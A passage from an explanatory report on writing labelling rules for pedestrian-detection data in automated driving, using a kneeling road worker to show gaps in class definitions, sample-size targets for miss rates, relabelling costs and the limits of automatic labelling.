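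This evidence is weak. A cause counts as addressed if the card or template has a mechanism that could prevent it, but the parties can still fill in a field badly. For example, the edge-case type is meant to deal with unforeseen scenarios, but people can only write rules for scenarios they foresee. Three DARS researchers also co-wrote the list of errors or its companion interview study. They acknowledge that their mapping may be biased, and report only informal positive feedback from industry partners. No company has yet tried DARS in a real labelling project.

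### The sample definitions and the road worker

The demonstration takes details from SMIRK's safety case, but not the construction worker. The card defines a pedestrian as "any live person on foot (walking, running, standing)", including anyone pushing a bicycle or scooter. A rider is a person on a bicycle, e-scooter or skateboard.

The kneeling worker is alive and not riding anything, but counts as "on foot" only if the words in brackets are examples. An annotator who reads them as a complete list has no class for the worker. A worker seated on a road roller fits neither class on either reading. A flagger is clearly a pedestrian, but neither the card nor nuScenes has a way to mark who is directing traffic.

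Other parts of the card might still lead an annotator to label the kneeling worker. The card says that missing a road user is a safety failure, which gives annotators good reason to draw a box. They must also flag ambiguous images, which the engineers and the annotation company discuss in a weekly call. But an annotator who feels sure that kneeling people do not count will not flag the image. The weekly audit may not catch the omission either, because the auditors use the same definition. Replacing the words in brackets with "in any posture" would make the definition clearly include kneeling people.

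One of the sample exception rules affects road workers more directly. Annotators must flag any data showing a person on foot, moving or stationary, on a rural road or highway, and reviewers check that no such frames remain in the dataset. This makes sense for a braking system that works only in cities, and it keeps annotators from labelling scenes where the system won't operate.

It also means that the company cannot reuse the dataset to train a car to recognise people on highways, where lane closures put workers close to fast traffic. If it later extends its system to highways, it will have to label those scenes from the beginning. Storing the flagged frames instead of deleting them could make this cheaper, because labellers could use the flags to find the scenes.

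### A worked requirement for road workers

The derivation by Nolte and colleagues ends with a requirement too vague for annotators to use. DARS provides a way to write precise rules but doesn't ensure that anyone will think of road workers. The following table combines the two approaches in an invented example, and the numbers would differ for a real vehicle.

| Step | Content for the road worker |
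|---|---|
| Hazard | The car could hit a person working in or beside a traffic lane. |
| Required behaviour | At 40 km/h, the car detects the worker from at least 40 metres away, slows down gently and allows for a step into the lane. |
| Class and attributes | "Person", with attributes for posture, working on the road and directing traffic. Annotators can answer "can't tell" for each attribute. |
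| Labelling rule | When a live person outside a closed vehicle is visible on or beside the road, including in a closed lane, the annotator shall draw a box and label it "person", whatever the posture or clothing. |
| Reason | The car must not hit anyone, and a worker may step back into traffic without looking. |
| Example image | A worker without a vest kneels behind a barrier, half hidden by a cone. |
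| Minimum number of examples | The test data include 473 separate encounters with road workers, at least 100 of them with workers who are kneeling or crouching. |
| Miss-rate target | The detector misses fewer than 1% of road workers at 40 metres, counted separately from other people. |
| Unsettled cases | The annotator labels the figure "person" and flags the image. The guide's owner decides within a week and adds the image and the decision to the guide. |

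The distance of 40 metres comes from the required behaviour. At 11.1 metres per second, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes

11.1² / (2 × 2) ≈ 31 metres,

and a delay of half a second adds almost 6 metres. Rounding up to 40 leaves a small margin.

The miss-rate target determines how many encounters are needed. As in Patel and Jung's calculation, 299 independent encounters without a miss would show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If the company decides in advance to tolerate one miss, it needs 473 encounters. Even if the detector misses none of the 100 kneeling or crouching workers, its miss rate for such workers could be almost 3%.

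These have to be different workers in different places. SMIRK's 67,600 images of its worker would count as one worker, however many scenarios he appears in. No similar formula gives the number of training examples, so the company would have to keep adding them until the separate miss rate meets the target.

The target also requires a record of workers that does not depend on ordinary labelling. The company could record scenes at roadworks where it knows who was present, or stage scenes on a test track.

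Annotators applying the rule may still disagree about whether a few pixels behind an excavator are a person, or whether a surveyor in a plain jacket is working on the road. Disagreement about the surveyor matters less because it affects only an attribute, so the car would still treat the surveyor as a person.

The table's first row is still the weakest point, because everything else depends on someone having listed the hazard. A HAZOP session or a road-maintenance crew that reads the class list might identify it, but neither the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle nor the DARS template guarantees that the hazard will be listed.

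### Changing the definition later

A company might discover the gap after its annotators have labelled a million images. The rules in the DARS demonstration require a record of which version of the guide the annotators used for each batch of labels, and retraining of all active annotators for each major new version. The company can therefore tell which images were labelled before the change, but not which of those contain road workers, because the annotators did not mark them.

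If annotators spend ten seconds checking each of the million images, the work takes about 2,800 hours. Software can shorten the search. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a system that finds images matching a written phrase, so engineers could search for "road worker" and have people check the results. Such a search will probably miss some of the half-hidden figures that matter most.

The company has to relabel the old images or leave them out of training. Applying the new rule only to new images would be cheaper, but it can recreate the original problem. Suppose that 70% of the images of kneeling workers are old and unlabelled, while 30% are new and correctly labelled. By the calculation in the first section, a model trained on all of them would give a kneeling worker a probability of 0.3 of being a person, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it would still miss every kneeling worker.

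It then has to retrain the model, which Abbaspour and colleagues warn can unpredictably affect properties that engineers have already verified. The company must repeat its earlier tests, and it can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones unless it also corrects the labels in the test data. Writing "in any posture" at the start would have taken almost no effort and could have avoided this rework.

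### Automatic labelling

Automatic labelling reduces some of these costs, because a company can apply a new definition by running the software again. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, software that outlines objects for annotators can cut manual work by about a third. They also warn that labelling models make unpredictable errors, which people are therefore slow to find.

Automatic labelling still needs someone to write the class definition, and it makes an unclear definition harder to notice. Human annotators with a vague guide disagree, which reveals the problem. A program tends to apply one interpretation to similar images, so its labels can look consistent even when they leave out every kneeling worker. A second program that checks the first may not help if both learned from similar labels.

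DARS predicts that annotators will become checkers who compare automatic labels with the written rules. A checker who looks only at the boxes a program has drawn will easily overlook a worker the program missed. For at least a sample of images, checkers should therefore search for people before they see the program's labels.
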